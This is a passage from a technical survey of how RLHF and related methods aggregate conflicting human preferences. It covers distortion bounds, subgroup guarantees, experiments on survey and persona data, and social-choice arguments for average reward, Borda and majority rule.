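Let $c$ make up 99% of the comparison distribution, with the rest split equally between $a$ and $b$. Nearly every comparison involving $a$ or $b$ is then against $c$. Both usually lose, but $b$ wins 3.6% of the time and $a$ wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore ranks $b$ above $a$, although 71% of annotators prefer $a$.

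Without a penalty, the mistake doesn't reduce average reward, because $c$ has both the highest fitted reward and the highest average reward. But suppose there is a penalty, and the reference policy almost never produces $c$ and is equally likely to produce $a$ or $b$. If $c$ is rare enough, the penalty prevents training from making it likely, so training only shifts probability from $a$ to $b$. In the limit, RLHF achieves an average reward of 0.03 when 0.194 was available, which is 6.5 times as much.

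In the general version, the majority's reward for $a$ is $1/\eta$ and the minority's share shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta}$. If the minority is just large enough to put $b$ ahead, the loss grows roughly as $e^\eta/(3.4\,\eta)$. At $\eta=10$, the loss exceeds a factor of 600, while Nash learning can lose at most a factor of 5.

However, the example works only if $c$ is very rare. The fitted score of $b$ is only 0.048 above that of $a$, while $c$ is 3.3 above $b$. The penalty strength $\lambda$ must be about 0.016 for $b$ to come out ahead of $a$ by 95 to 5. At that strength, training multiplies the odds of $c$ over $b$ by more than $10^{87}$, so RLHF would choose $c$, the best response, unless the reference policy gives it a probability of around $10^{-90}$ or less.

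Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the comparison distribution and the reference policy. Let $\Gamma$ be an upper bound on the log ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give to a response. In what they call a representative regime of penalty strengths, the distortion of RLHF grows in proportion to $\eta\,\Gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, it grows in proportion to $\eta$, the best possible rate. Gölz and colleagues had left that case open.

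The result is for RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted rewards before training the policy. Clipping could help in the three-response example if it raised all low scores to a floor above those of both $a$ and $b$. The two would then tie, training would leave their probabilities equal, and the average reward would be about 0.112 instead of 0.03. According to Brodkey and colleagues, the theorem for matching distributions assumes unlimited comparisons and a sharpness of at least 1.

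In the matching case, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* proves that RLHF achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible average reward. This guaranteed fraction shrinks in proportion to $1/\eta$, with an unspecified constant. No method limited to one comparison per annotator can guarantee more than 39% of the best average reward at $\eta=5$, so RLHF's guarantee is close to the best possible. The paper's lay summary describes the resulting model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

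The summary also describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The distributions match if the developer collects comparisons on responses sampled from the reference policy. If the responses come from another model, the mismatch can be large even when the two models write similarly, because probability ratios multiply over the length of a text. If the other model gives each token (a word or part of a word) of a 300-token answer twice the probability that the reference policy gives it, the logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer is 300 × ln 2, or about 208. A bound proportional to $\Gamma$ then allows a large loss. The actual loss may be much smaller, since the bound depends on the most mismatched response.

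### Guarantees for subgroups

A policy can do well on average across the whole population but badly for part of it. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee of Nash learning to many groups, for a model that receives its user's group memberships as input and can respond differently to different users. For each group, they compare the trained policy with the best single policy for that group within the same distance of the reference policy. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), achieves a distortion of at most $\kappa(\eta)$ for every group simultaneously, given enough data and one comparison per user.

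If the groups did not overlap, a developer could run Nash learning separately on each. But the same person may be a student, a parent and a nurse, and can receive only one answer. Treating each combination of memberships as its own group could require $2^k$ policies for $k$ groups, with very little data for most of them.

GLHF instead keeps one policy and one weight per group. When a user arrives, the method mixes the policies of that user's groups according to their weights and learning rates, and the user compares two responses. The method then updates each of those groups' policies towards the response the user preferred, and gives more weight to the policies that did better than the mixture. The final policy is the average over all rounds. The error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the data, and the number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor.

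The factor $\kappa(\eta)$ cannot be improved if group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences. If it does reveal something, the results can be much better. Let $\bar r^*$ be the average reward of the best single policy for a group, and let $\bar r_{\max}$ be the average if every member could have their own favourite response. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the trained policy gives the group an average reward of at least

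$$\bar r^*-(\kappa(\eta)-1)\,(\bar r_{\max}-\bar r^*).$$

The proof applies the two straight lines to the gap in reward between each response and a person's favourite, not to the rewards themselves. If all members share a favourite response and the penalty allows the policy to choose it, the last bracket is zero and the group loses nothing. If $\bar r^*$ is 0.80 and $\bar r_{\max}$ is 0.85, the guarantee at $\eta=5$ is 0.72, or 90% of the best, compared with 39% in the worst case.

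Serving different people different responses can achieve a higher average reward than the best single policy. Suppose half the population assigns reward 1 to response A and 0 to response B, and the other half does the reverse. Any single policy has an average reward of one half, while a model that knows which half each user belongs to can achieve 1. The ratio of the best single policy's average reward to the trained model's, measured over the whole population, is then one half.

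### What worst-case ratios leave open

The populations used for these bounds are carefully balanced, and most of their contests are nearly tied or, in the exponential case, depend on small differences between rare wins. There may be no loss when one response clearly beats another. At $\eta=5$, a response that wins at least two thirds of its comparisons with a rival has the higher average reward in any population. The formula for groups also applies to ordinary Nash learning if we treat the whole population as one group, so a population whose members nearly agree on the best response cannot lose much average reward.

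The ratios also depend on where the reward scale starts. In the Pell Grant case, rewards run from 0 to 6 at a sharpness of 1, which is equivalent to rewards from 0 to 1 at a sharpness of 6. The guarantee for Nash learning is a factor of 3.0, and the actual loss is a factor of 1.5. Now suppose every answer is worth an extra 5 to everyone, because any answer from the chatbot is better than none. This changes nobody's choices, and the difference in average reward is still 0.4. But the averages become 6.2 and 5.8, so the loss falls to a factor of 1.07, while the guarantee weakens to a factor of 5.5 because rewards now run up to 11.

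A method with a better worst case can yield a lower average reward on a particular population. In the altered table in the first section, Borda chooses $b$, which has the highest average reward (1.25). Nash learning chooses $a$, with an average of 1.10, because $a$ wins both of its pairwise comparisons.

A developer who already has comparison data may care more about the worst population that could have produced those data than about the worst possible population. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik study this narrower question for noise-free rankings and linear rewards. They use linear programming to find the choice with the smallest worst-case ratio for a given set of votes. They calculate this ratio from the least favourable rewards that fit the votes, without accounting for how likely those rewards are.

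Measured losses can be much smaller than the bounds. Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. At a sharpness of 4, the ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.09, while the theoretical limit is 2.07. When the simulated choices had no noise, the theory gave no guarantee, but the ratio was still only 1.08.

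## What experiments have measured

Measuring how far a reward model departs from average reward requires knowing each annotator's rewards. Nobody can observe these directly, so every experiment below that makes this comparison uses a substitute. Some researchers invent the rewards, others fit them to survey answers or to people's choices, and one team asked a language model to impersonate survey respondents.

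### Small populations with invented rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the Borda theorem on options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone's reward for an option $a$ below 0.8 is simply $a$. For options from 0.8 upwards, half the comparisons come from people whose reward is $2a$ and half from people whose reward is 0. The average reward is therefore $a$ throughout, and the best option is $a=1$. With noise-free choices and uniform sampling, the Borda scores are

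$$B(a)=\begin{cases}a+0.1 & \text{if } a<0.8,\\ 0.5a+0.05 & \text{if } a\ge 0.8.\end{cases}$$

An option with an average reward just below 0.8 has a Borda score of almost 0.9. The option with the highest average reward has a Borda score of 0.55, the same as an option with an average reward of 0.45. The reward model trained on these pairwise comparisons closely followed the Borda scores, not the average rewards.

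Shirali and colleagues ran a similar test on DPO. Prompts and responses are numbers from 1 to 40, arranged in a circle. Three equally common types of annotator want a response 10 places before the prompt, at the prompt, or 10 places after it. Each type's reward falls linearly to zero as the response moves away from its ideal. The researchers chose reward functions for which the average-reward policy favours responses about 10 places to either side of the prompt. DPO instead favoured responses close to the prompt, the compromise between the two outer types, and its ranking largely matched the Borda ranking.

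Experiments in the same environment also tested two remedies from the section on recovering the average. The variance correction, which uses pairs of labels from the same person, moved the policy towards the two outer positions at the theoretical strength of $\alpha=1$, and further at higher strengths. The consensus loss, which trains only on unanimous panels, produced a policy close to the best one. Both tests used large simulated datasets and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Whether the variance correction helps also depends on the population, since it made the estimated gap worse in the earlier 70/30 example.

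### Party groups in survey data

For a less artificial population, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In one question, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers grouped respondents into annotator types by political leaning, with 48% Democratic, 45% Republican and 7% neither.

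The survey records how many people in each group chose each answer, but not how much they preferred it. To get rewards, the researchers assumed that a group chooses an answer with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. An answer's fitted reward is then the logarithm of the share of the group that chose it, plus a constant. If 40% of a group picks one answer and 10% picks another, the reward gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and the first answer should win 80% of head-to-head comparisons.

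With these rewards and uniform sampling, Borda ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, which was the Republicans' first choice and the second choice of people with no leaning. The Borda winner also changed when the researchers moved a fifth of the probability in the comparison distribution from some answers to others (a total variation distance of 0.2).

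They chose this question to illustrate the mismatch. In an appendix, they report that Borda and average reward agreed on most of the questions they examined, possibly because the party groups often gave very similar answers.

They also tested how sensitive Borda is to the comparison distribution on 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. For each question, they used a linear program to look for the distribution closest to uniform that would change the Borda ranking while still including every answer. They found one for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer changed in 136 (9%). In half the cases, the distance from uniform was less than 0.23. With three answers, a distance of 0.23 is roughly the difference between equal shares and shares of 56%, 22% and 22%.

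These figures include every question on which some change of distribution could alter the ranking. An arbitrary change of the same size would alter it less often, because the linear program selects the most effective change. For the other 80% of questions, the choice of comparison distribution does not affect the ranking.

The fitted rewards are also hard to defend when the answers form a scale. Suppose that in one group 40% answer "very likely", 10% "somewhat likely", 20% "not too likely" and 30% "not at all likely". The model predicts that "somewhat likely" would win only 25% of comparisons with "not at all likely". But people who answered "very likely" would surely choose "somewhat likely" over "not at all likely", so "somewhat likely" should win at least 50%. The Borda scores and average rewards in this study come from the model, since nobody asked the respondents to compare pairs of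 answers. The respondents were also describing their own plans, not choosing an answer for everyone.

### A language model with three types of annotator

Shirali and colleagues then fine-tuned Meta's open-weight language model Llama-3-8B on prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They discarded the human labels and invented three equally common types of annotator, who prefer long, short and medium-length texts respectively. Each type's reward depends only on the total number of tokens in the prompt and response, so the true average reward is known exactly for all 160,800 training pairs and 17,104 test pairs.

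In the ordinary dataset, one randomly chosen annotator type labelled each pair. For the consensus dataset, the researchers drew one label from each of the three types and repeated this until the three labels agreed. The table shows how often the trained models ranked test pairs in the same order as average reward does. Each figure is a mean over five runs with different random seeds.

| Trained model | Ordinary labels | Consensus labels | Gain in individual runs |
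|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 points |
| Policy | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 points |

The consensus labels helped in every run, removing about two fifths of the errors for reward models but only about an eighth for policies. Most of the disagreement between the DPO policy and average reward must therefore have some other cause, such as imperfect training.

The comparison favors the consensus method because both datasets contain the same number of pairs, but the consensus dataset uses more labels. A consensus pair takes 12 labels on average if all three annotator types are indifferent, and many more if they strongly disagree. Simulated annotators can answer the same question repeatedly with fresh noise, but real people would probably remember their previous answer.

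The accuracy measure also counts every pair equally. A model loses as much accuracy for reversing two responses with nearly equal averages as for ranking a far worse response above a better one. The 4.3-point gain therefore doesn't measure how much average reward the users would gain.

### Two hundred simulated personas

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on a more varied population. They selected 200 people from a collection of "digital twins", which are descriptions of real Americans based on their answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave a summary of each person's survey answers to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they extracted the probability that the model, in the role of each person, would prefer the first response.

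They then fitted a linear reward vector with 2,880 entries to each persona's probabilities, using features from another language model, gpt-oss-20b. They treated the mean of the 200 vectors as the true average reward. To create training data, they drew personas at random and simulated each persona's choices from its fitted reward.

With 200,000 comparisons, ordinary reward learning produced a vector 63° from the true average. The sign estimator reduced the angle to 41°, and reduced the share of pairs on which the fitted reward contradicted the average from about 13% to just under 8%. The population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption behind the estimator's guarantee, so the method can help even when that assumption fails.

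Both methods rank these answers better than one would expect from the angles. If feature differences pointed equally often in every direction, vectors 63° apart would rank 63/180, or 35%, of pairs differently, and vectors 41° apart would rank 23% differently. The observed rates are much lower, so the vectors must differ mostly in directions that rarely affect the ranking of pairs in the dataset.

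Some of the error may also come from estimating 2,880 numbers with limited data. Training on 200 identical personas would show how much. In the original data, the preference probabilities of two randomly chosen personas differed by only 10 percentage points on average. When Aouad and colleagues artificially increased the differences between personas, the sign estimator's advantage grew, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from how ordinary reward learning handles disagreement.

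The researchers also compared the sign estimator with clustering, which uses the identity of each annotator. They used the expectation-maximisation algorithm described earlier to sort annotators into two, three or five segments. Two segments gave better results than ordinary reward learning, but performance got worse with three or five. The sign estimator beat all of them without using annotators' identities. However, each simulated annotator labelled only five pairs in the dataset they describe, which is very little evidence for assigning someone to a segment. Clustering might do better with 50 labels per person.

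The main uncertainty is whether the personas' rewards resemble those of the people they imitate. Language models given part of a person's survey answers predicted the rest with about 88% accuracy, but this did not test their predictions of choices between chatbot replies. A persona's reward gap is also calculated from GPT-4o-mini's confidence about which answer the person would choose, which can be high even when the preference hardly matters to the person.

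### Disagreement in human labels

Other studies keep the human labels and look for signs of disagreement, without calculating the average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number, an approach they call distributional preference learning. A wide distribution suggests that the response's score varies with the annotator or the labelling criteria.

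They summarised each model by its explained variance,

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of mean scores across responses}}{\text{variance of mean scores}+\text{average variance within a response}}.$$

Researchers trained the model on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, and both together without recording which criterion applied. One version of the model outputs a bell curve over scores, and the other outputs probabilities for a fixed list of scores. On the measure they used, a value of 1 would mean that the response alone determines its score.

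| Training labels | r², bell curve | r², list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowers the explained variance, $r^2$, in both versions, which reflects information missing from the models' inputs. But the two versions give very different values for the same data, so a single value of $r^2$ does not measure how much annotators disagree. The bell-curve model also treats the scores of two responses as independent, which fits differences in taste poorly.

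Mixing the criteria also affected how ordinary reward models scored responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Ranking answers by a very low percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean reduced the list-of-scores model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. That rule is deliberately cautious, and it estimates average reward no better than the mean score does.

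In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. After setting aside cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read a sample of these pairs to find the causes. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. This supports treating much of the disagreement as a difference in taste, although the researchers inferred the causes without asking the annotators.

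They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores indicated that annotators were divided. They measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agree, where 0.5 is chance. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made little difference. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, gave its preferred response a 76% chance of winning on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

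With unlimited labels and freely adjustable scores, an even split on a pair would pull its score gap towards zero. These models had three to five labels per pair and had to predict scores for unfamiliar responses, so they learned general features such as length or format and applied them whether or not annotators agreed. Models that predicted distributions did better, and the versions that Zhang and colleagues designed scored 0.58 to 0.65. All these models date from 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

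### Datasets that record who chose

Datasets that record which annotator gave each response should allow a more realistic test, because researchers can fit rewards to each person. PRISM is the best known. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that PRISM's 1,500 participants completed a survey about their background and values, then talked with language models and rated the models' responses.

Two problems make it hard to simply average these ratings. First, participants chose their own prompts, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes, so the dataset has few responses that many people rated. Second, annotators use the 0–100 scale differently, as reported in *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate reward models for individual raters. Some projects also discard the size of the difference between ratings. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026)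 converts any difference in score into a preference, so a one-point difference counts as much as a 90-point one. That study tests how the makeup of the annotator pool affects the trained model and doesn't compare aggregation rules.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced a newer dataset, Community Alignment, with individual preferences from several countries. The paper found that language models' responses to a prompt are often too alike for existing methods to learn how people's preferences differ, so the dataset uses responses that were deliberately made different from each other. An experiment on ordinary response pairs may find little disagreement because the responses are so similar, even if the annotators' preferences differ.

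In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) used the Community Alignment dataset to compare average-reward maximisation with ordinary RLHF. They described each response by 15 interpretable features and fitted a separate linear Bradley-Terry reward to the choices of each of 2,387 annotators. They calculated how much better or worse each annotator would fare under several policies than under a random choice between the two responses.

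In this linear setting, a model trained on pooled labels provably gives everyone the same expected reward as a lottery that picks a random annotator for each pair and follows that person's choice. The result requires training and deployment pairs to have the same distribution.

This comparison measures more than ranking errors. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from the first response, 30% lose 1, and choices are noise-free. The average gain is 0.4. A policy that always gives the first response improves on a coin flip by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The lottery gives the first response 70% of the time, so it improves on a coin flip by only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 40% of the possible improvement, even though both methods rank the responses correctly. A developer could recover most of the shortfall by training the policy more aggressively on the same reward model.

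On the Community Alignment dataset, both RLHF and the policy that maximises average reward left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. On this dataset and three others, covering kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, a lottery over annotators' favourite policies lost only a limited fraction of the best average reward. Ordinary RLHF is equivalent to this lottery if choices are noise-free and each annotator is equally likely to label any pair. Wojtowicz and colleagues say the loss was limited because no small group with very strong preferences was opposed by a nearly indifferent majority.

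This is some of the best evidence that populations like the one in the Pell Grant case may be uncommon, but the rewards are estimates. A person whose few choices happen to fit a linear rule perfectly can appear to have extremely strong preferences, unless the fitting method limits the length of the reward vector. The 15 features may also miss a fact that matters greatly to a few people, such as whether an answer mentions a grant. For the main comparison on Community Alignment, the researchers scaled up the fitted preferences until choices were almost noise-free, so the simulated labels are more consistent than the real ones.

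A smaller study with real annotator identities found almost no benefit from modeling groups of annotators separately. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups. A pooled reward model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices correctly, while the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three accuracies are so close to chance that they provide little evidence about aggregation. The study also tested only how well each model predicted choices, not whether it followed average reward.

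### What a direct test would require

A direct test would need many people to judge the same responses to the same prompts. It would also need a separate measure of how much each response matters to them, because pairwise choices cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful labelling.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but researchers would need to calibrate them between people. They could instead ask how much money or time people would give up to get the better answer. Money would be a poor measure in the Pell Grant case, because the students who would benefit most have the least money. For some prompts, researchers could track outcomes, such as whether a student applied for aid.

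The researchers could then train one reward model on pooled comparisons and another on the measured averages, using the same responses and the same base model. They would train a policy on each and measure how much reward new people from the same population get from its responses. The difference between the two policies would show how much average reward is lost with ordinary RLHF, which can't be determined from pairwise accuracy. A control group of simulated annotators with identical rewards would help separate the effect of aggregation from ordinary training error.

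Even if individual reward gaps have a standard deviation ten times the average gap, 400 people are enough to put the average two standard errors from zero for one pair of responses. PRISM had almost four times as many participants, but they did not all rate the same responses.

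## Which aggregate should one model serve

A direct test could show how much average reward a model loses, but not whether average reward is the right thing to maximise. Two theorems support maximising the average, but neither specifies how to compare one person's rewards with another's. The choice between aggregates depends largely on how a developer makes that comparison.

### Harsanyi's theorem

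In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under a few conditions, a society must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Aouad and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues both cite this theorem to justify their targets. The conditions concern lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance:

- each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, as the standard axioms of rational choice under risk require;
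- society's preferences satisfy the same axioms;
- if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

A further condition, that society treats people symmetrically, makes the weights equal.

The third condition implies that an option's value to society depends only on the list of people's utilities, so we can write it as $W(u_1,\dots,u_K)$. If a coin flip decides between two responses, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two responses, and the second condition implies that society's value is also the average of its two values. The same holds for any other odds, with a weighted average. $W$ is therefore linear between any two points, so it is a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant.

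The condition on society is the easiest to dispute. Suppose response A benefits only one person, and response B benefits only another person by the same amount. Someone who cares about fairness might prefer a coin flip to either response, because it gives both people a chance. The axioms forbid this preference, since the coin flip must be worth exactly the average of A and B.

The theorem suits language models in that a trained policy is a lottery over responses, but the rewards fit less well. Aouad and colleagues note that their utilities describe definite outcomes, while Harsanyi's describe lotteries. If the rewards of 0, 1 and 4 for short, medium and long summaries were Harsanyi's utilities, the annotator who gave them would be indifferent between a medium summary and a lottery with a 25% chance of a long one and a 75% chance of a short one. Comparison labels provide no evidence about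 whether the annotator is indifferent between these options.

The theorem also doesn't put different people's utilities on a common scale. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten changes neither that person's preferences nor society's ranking. Equal weights therefore have no definite meaning until someone decides how to compare utilities between people.

### Rewards without a fixed zero

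Shirali and colleagues note that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so each type's rewards are known only up to an added constant. They look for ways to combine the types' rewards for a response that rank responses the same way whatever the constants are, and conclude that only affine combinations (weighted sums plus a constant) qualify. They argue that average reward is the natural choice among these because any other would weigh people unequally.

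The result excludes two well-known alternatives. Max-min ranks a response by the lowest reward any type gets from it. Nash welfare multiplies the types' rewards, which favours equality. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a reward of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare ranks the first response higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

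Consider two equally common types and two responses.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Type 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Minimum (max-min) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product (Nash welfare) | 7 | 7.5 |

If we add 1 to both of type 1's rewards, B's minimum rises to 2.5 while A's stays at 2, so max-min switches from A to B. If we instead add 4 to both of type 2's rewards, the products become 21 for A and 13.5 for B, so Nash welfare switches from B to A. B's average reward is 0.5 higher than A's throughout.

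For the proof, let $f$ combine a list of rewards $\mathbf r$ into one number, and let $\mathbf c$ be a list of constants. Shirali and colleagues require that

$$f(\mathbf r_2+\mathbf c)-f(\mathbf r_1+\mathbf c)$$

depend only on $\mathbf r_2-\mathbf r_1$. It follows that $f(\mathbf r)-f(\mathbf 0)$ is additive, and an additive function that is also continuous must be linear. This requirement is right for a policy trained with a penalty, because such a policy depends on the sizes of the gaps in $f$. It is stronger than necessary if only the ranking matters. The exponential of a sum is not affine, but it ranks responses the same way whatever the constants are. However, it ranks them exactly as the sum does, so this exception doesn't readmit max-min or Nash welfare.

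Borda is a more important exception. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that its rankings also stay the same whatever the constants are. The theorem doesn't cover Borda because a response's Borda score also depends on other responses' rewards. The theorem therefore supports average reward over max-min and Nash welfare, but not over Borda or pairwise majority.

The case against max-min and Nash welfare also depends on rewards having no fixed zero. Suppose all annotators compare other responses with the same baseline, such as a polite refusal, and the developer sets its reward to 0 for everyone. This fixes the constant in each annotator's reward, so both rules give a definite ranking. Aouad and colleagues' model already contains such a baseline, which they call the outside option. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's gain relative to a random choice between the two responses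 on offer, which requires no extra comparisons. Either baseline involves a value judgment. For example, a refusal is much worse for someone who urgently needs an answer than for someone who is idly curious.

### Whose units?

Averaging rewards across annotator types requires a common unit, but not a common zero. A Bradley-Terry fit measures each type's rewards in units of that type's own choice noise, so the units can differ between types. This is the main objection to averaging fitted rewards.

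In the table above, type 1 prefers A by 2 and picks it 88% of the time, while type 2 prefers B by 3 and picks it 95% of the time. Now suppose type 2's annotators label in a hurry, which halves their choice sharpness but leaves their preferences unchanged. They pick B only 82% of the time, and their fitted gap drops to 1.5. The average now favours A by 0.25.

Averaging fitted rewards gives more influence to people who choose consistently, who may only be more experienced or more fluent in the language of the task. If we let the scale of each type's rewards vary as freely as its zero point, the average fails Shirali and colleagues' test. Only weighted sums that follow a single type and ignore everyone else would pass.

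Halving type 2's rewards has a different effect on each rule, taking the baseline as zero.

| Fitted rewards | Average | Max-min | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B | A | B |
| Type 2's rewards halved | A | B | B |

Halving one type's rewards does not change the ranking by Nash welfare, because it halves both products. Nash welfare requires a zero point for rewards but no common unit, average reward requires a common unit but no zero point, and max-min requires both.

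Pooling the labels limits the problem but does not avoid it. When type 2 annotators hurry, A's win rate rises from 46% to 53%, so an ordinary reward model also switches to A. But however sharp their choices become, A's win rate cannot fall below 44%, whereas the average gap in favour of B can grow without limit.

Choice noise is a defensible unit if the smallest difference a person reliably notices matters equally to everyone. But a professional editor might notice ten grades of quality between a bad summary and a good one, where a casual reader notices three. The editor's preference would then count about three times as much, and it is hard to see why it should.

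Annotators can also be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to the strength of their preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people often answer survey questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may weakly prefer it, or may be reacting to the wording or order of the options. A Bradley-Terry model would assign a reward gap of 1.1 in either case.

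Ghafouri and colleagues also found, in PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, that inconsistency is biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Giving consistent annotators more weight can therefore change which answers a model learns to avoid.

### Ways to put people on one scale

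The simplest fix is to give everyone the same reward range, as Gölz and colleagues do when they require rewards between 0 and 1. If we stretch each person's rewards to fill that range on a single prompt with two responses, the gap between the responses becomes 1 for everyone, and averaging rewards is equivalent to counting votes. In the Pell Grant case, the low-income students' gain of 6 would count the same as the other students' loss of 1.

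A developer can instead equalise each person's total over many prompts. Suppose high-income students have a gap of 1 on each of 20 prompts, while low-income students have a gap of 6 on the grant prompt and 1 on the other 19. The grant prompt then accounts for 5% of a high-income student's total and 24% of a low-income student's. The weighted average is 0.2 × 24% − 0.8 × 5% = 0.8% in favour of mentioning the grant. This method measures each concern only relative to the person's other concerns, so it ignores differences in how much people have at stake overall. The result also depends on which prompts the developer includes.

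Shared anchors address hurried labelling more directly. Everyone compares the same two anchor responses, and the developer divides each person's gaps by that person's anchor gap. If the anchor gap is 2.5 for both types when they work carefully, type 2's scaled gap is 3/2.5 = 1.2. Hurrying halves both gaps, so the scaled gap is still 1.2, and the average no longer reverses. The developer has to assume that the anchors matter equally to everyone and that hurrying affects all questions alike. The anchors also shouldn't be too easy to tell apart. With a gap of 6, an annotator picks the worse one only about once in 400 tries, so estimating the gap would take thousands of labels.

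Numerical ratings need a similar correction. *PEBS* estimates each rater's scale separately and pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's. But a rater may use the full scale because the answers matter more to them, and no calibration based on the ratings alone can distinguish that from habit.

Developers could also ask people what chance of getting their favourite answer they would accept in place of a guaranteed mediocre one. This would provide the utilities over lotteries that Harsanyi's theorem requires. But those utilities would still lack a common unit across people, because each person's choices compare outcomes only by that person's own preferences.

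### The case for counting votes

Developers who trust none of these scales can use Borda or pairwise majority. Each label counts as one vote, so nobody gains influence by claiming to care more. This hurts the low-income students in the Pell Grant case, but it can prevent harm in others. Suppose 5% of people would gain 30 from a reply that insults a religious group, and everyone else would lose 1. The reply raises average reward by 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.55, but it wins only 31% of comparisons with a neutral reply, and most people would think it should lose.

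Borda's other attraction is that, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, it selects a compromise to which no subgroup strongly objects. This is valuable when everyone has to use the same model, but Borda doesn't guarantee such a compromise. In an earlier example, a response that 10% of people found offensive won 56% of its comparisons. Borda also favours bland compromises, as in the example with three summaries.

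Majority rule can leave the same people on the losing side every time. If two groups make up 55% and 45% of the population and disagree on a hundred prompts, the larger group's preference wins on all hundred. *Hidden Consensus* cites work by Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021) showing that majority votes over labels can under-represent sociodemographic groups and pass that bias on to models trained on the resulting labels.

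Majorities can also form cycles, and a reward model must then contradict at least one majority. In the first section's cycle, where $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, a pooled reward model scores all three equally if they are equally common in the data. If $b$ makes up 40% of the responses shown and the others 30% each, $a$ scores highest, so the winner depends on how the developer samples responses.

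### Incentives to misreport

Annotators who care about the finished model may gain by labelling dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this under Borda. In the first section's population, 55% of people rank the responses $a$, $b$, $c$, but $b$ wins with 1.25 Borda points to $a$'s 1.10. Suppose some of $a$'s supporters falsely label $c$ as better than $b$. If they make up between 15% and 45% of the population, $b$ drops below 1.10 and $a$ wins. If all 55% do it, their last choice, $c$, rises to 1.20 and wins. Annotators therefore need some knowledge of how others will label to manipulate the result successfully.

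Under pairwise majority, no annotator in this population can gain by lying. Response $a$ already wins, and everyone who wants a different winner ranks $a$ last and already votes against it. Honest voting is always best under majority rule when there are only two responses. With three or more possible winners and no restriction on preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that an annotator can sometimes gain by lying under every deterministic rule except dictatorship.

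Averaging fitted rewards encourages annotators to exaggerate, which they can do through their choices alone. Someone with a reward gap of 2 in favor of A would normally pick A 88% of the time. If they pick it every time, the fitted gap grows without limit. In the two-type example, type 1 can reverse the average by picking A slightly more than 95% of the time.

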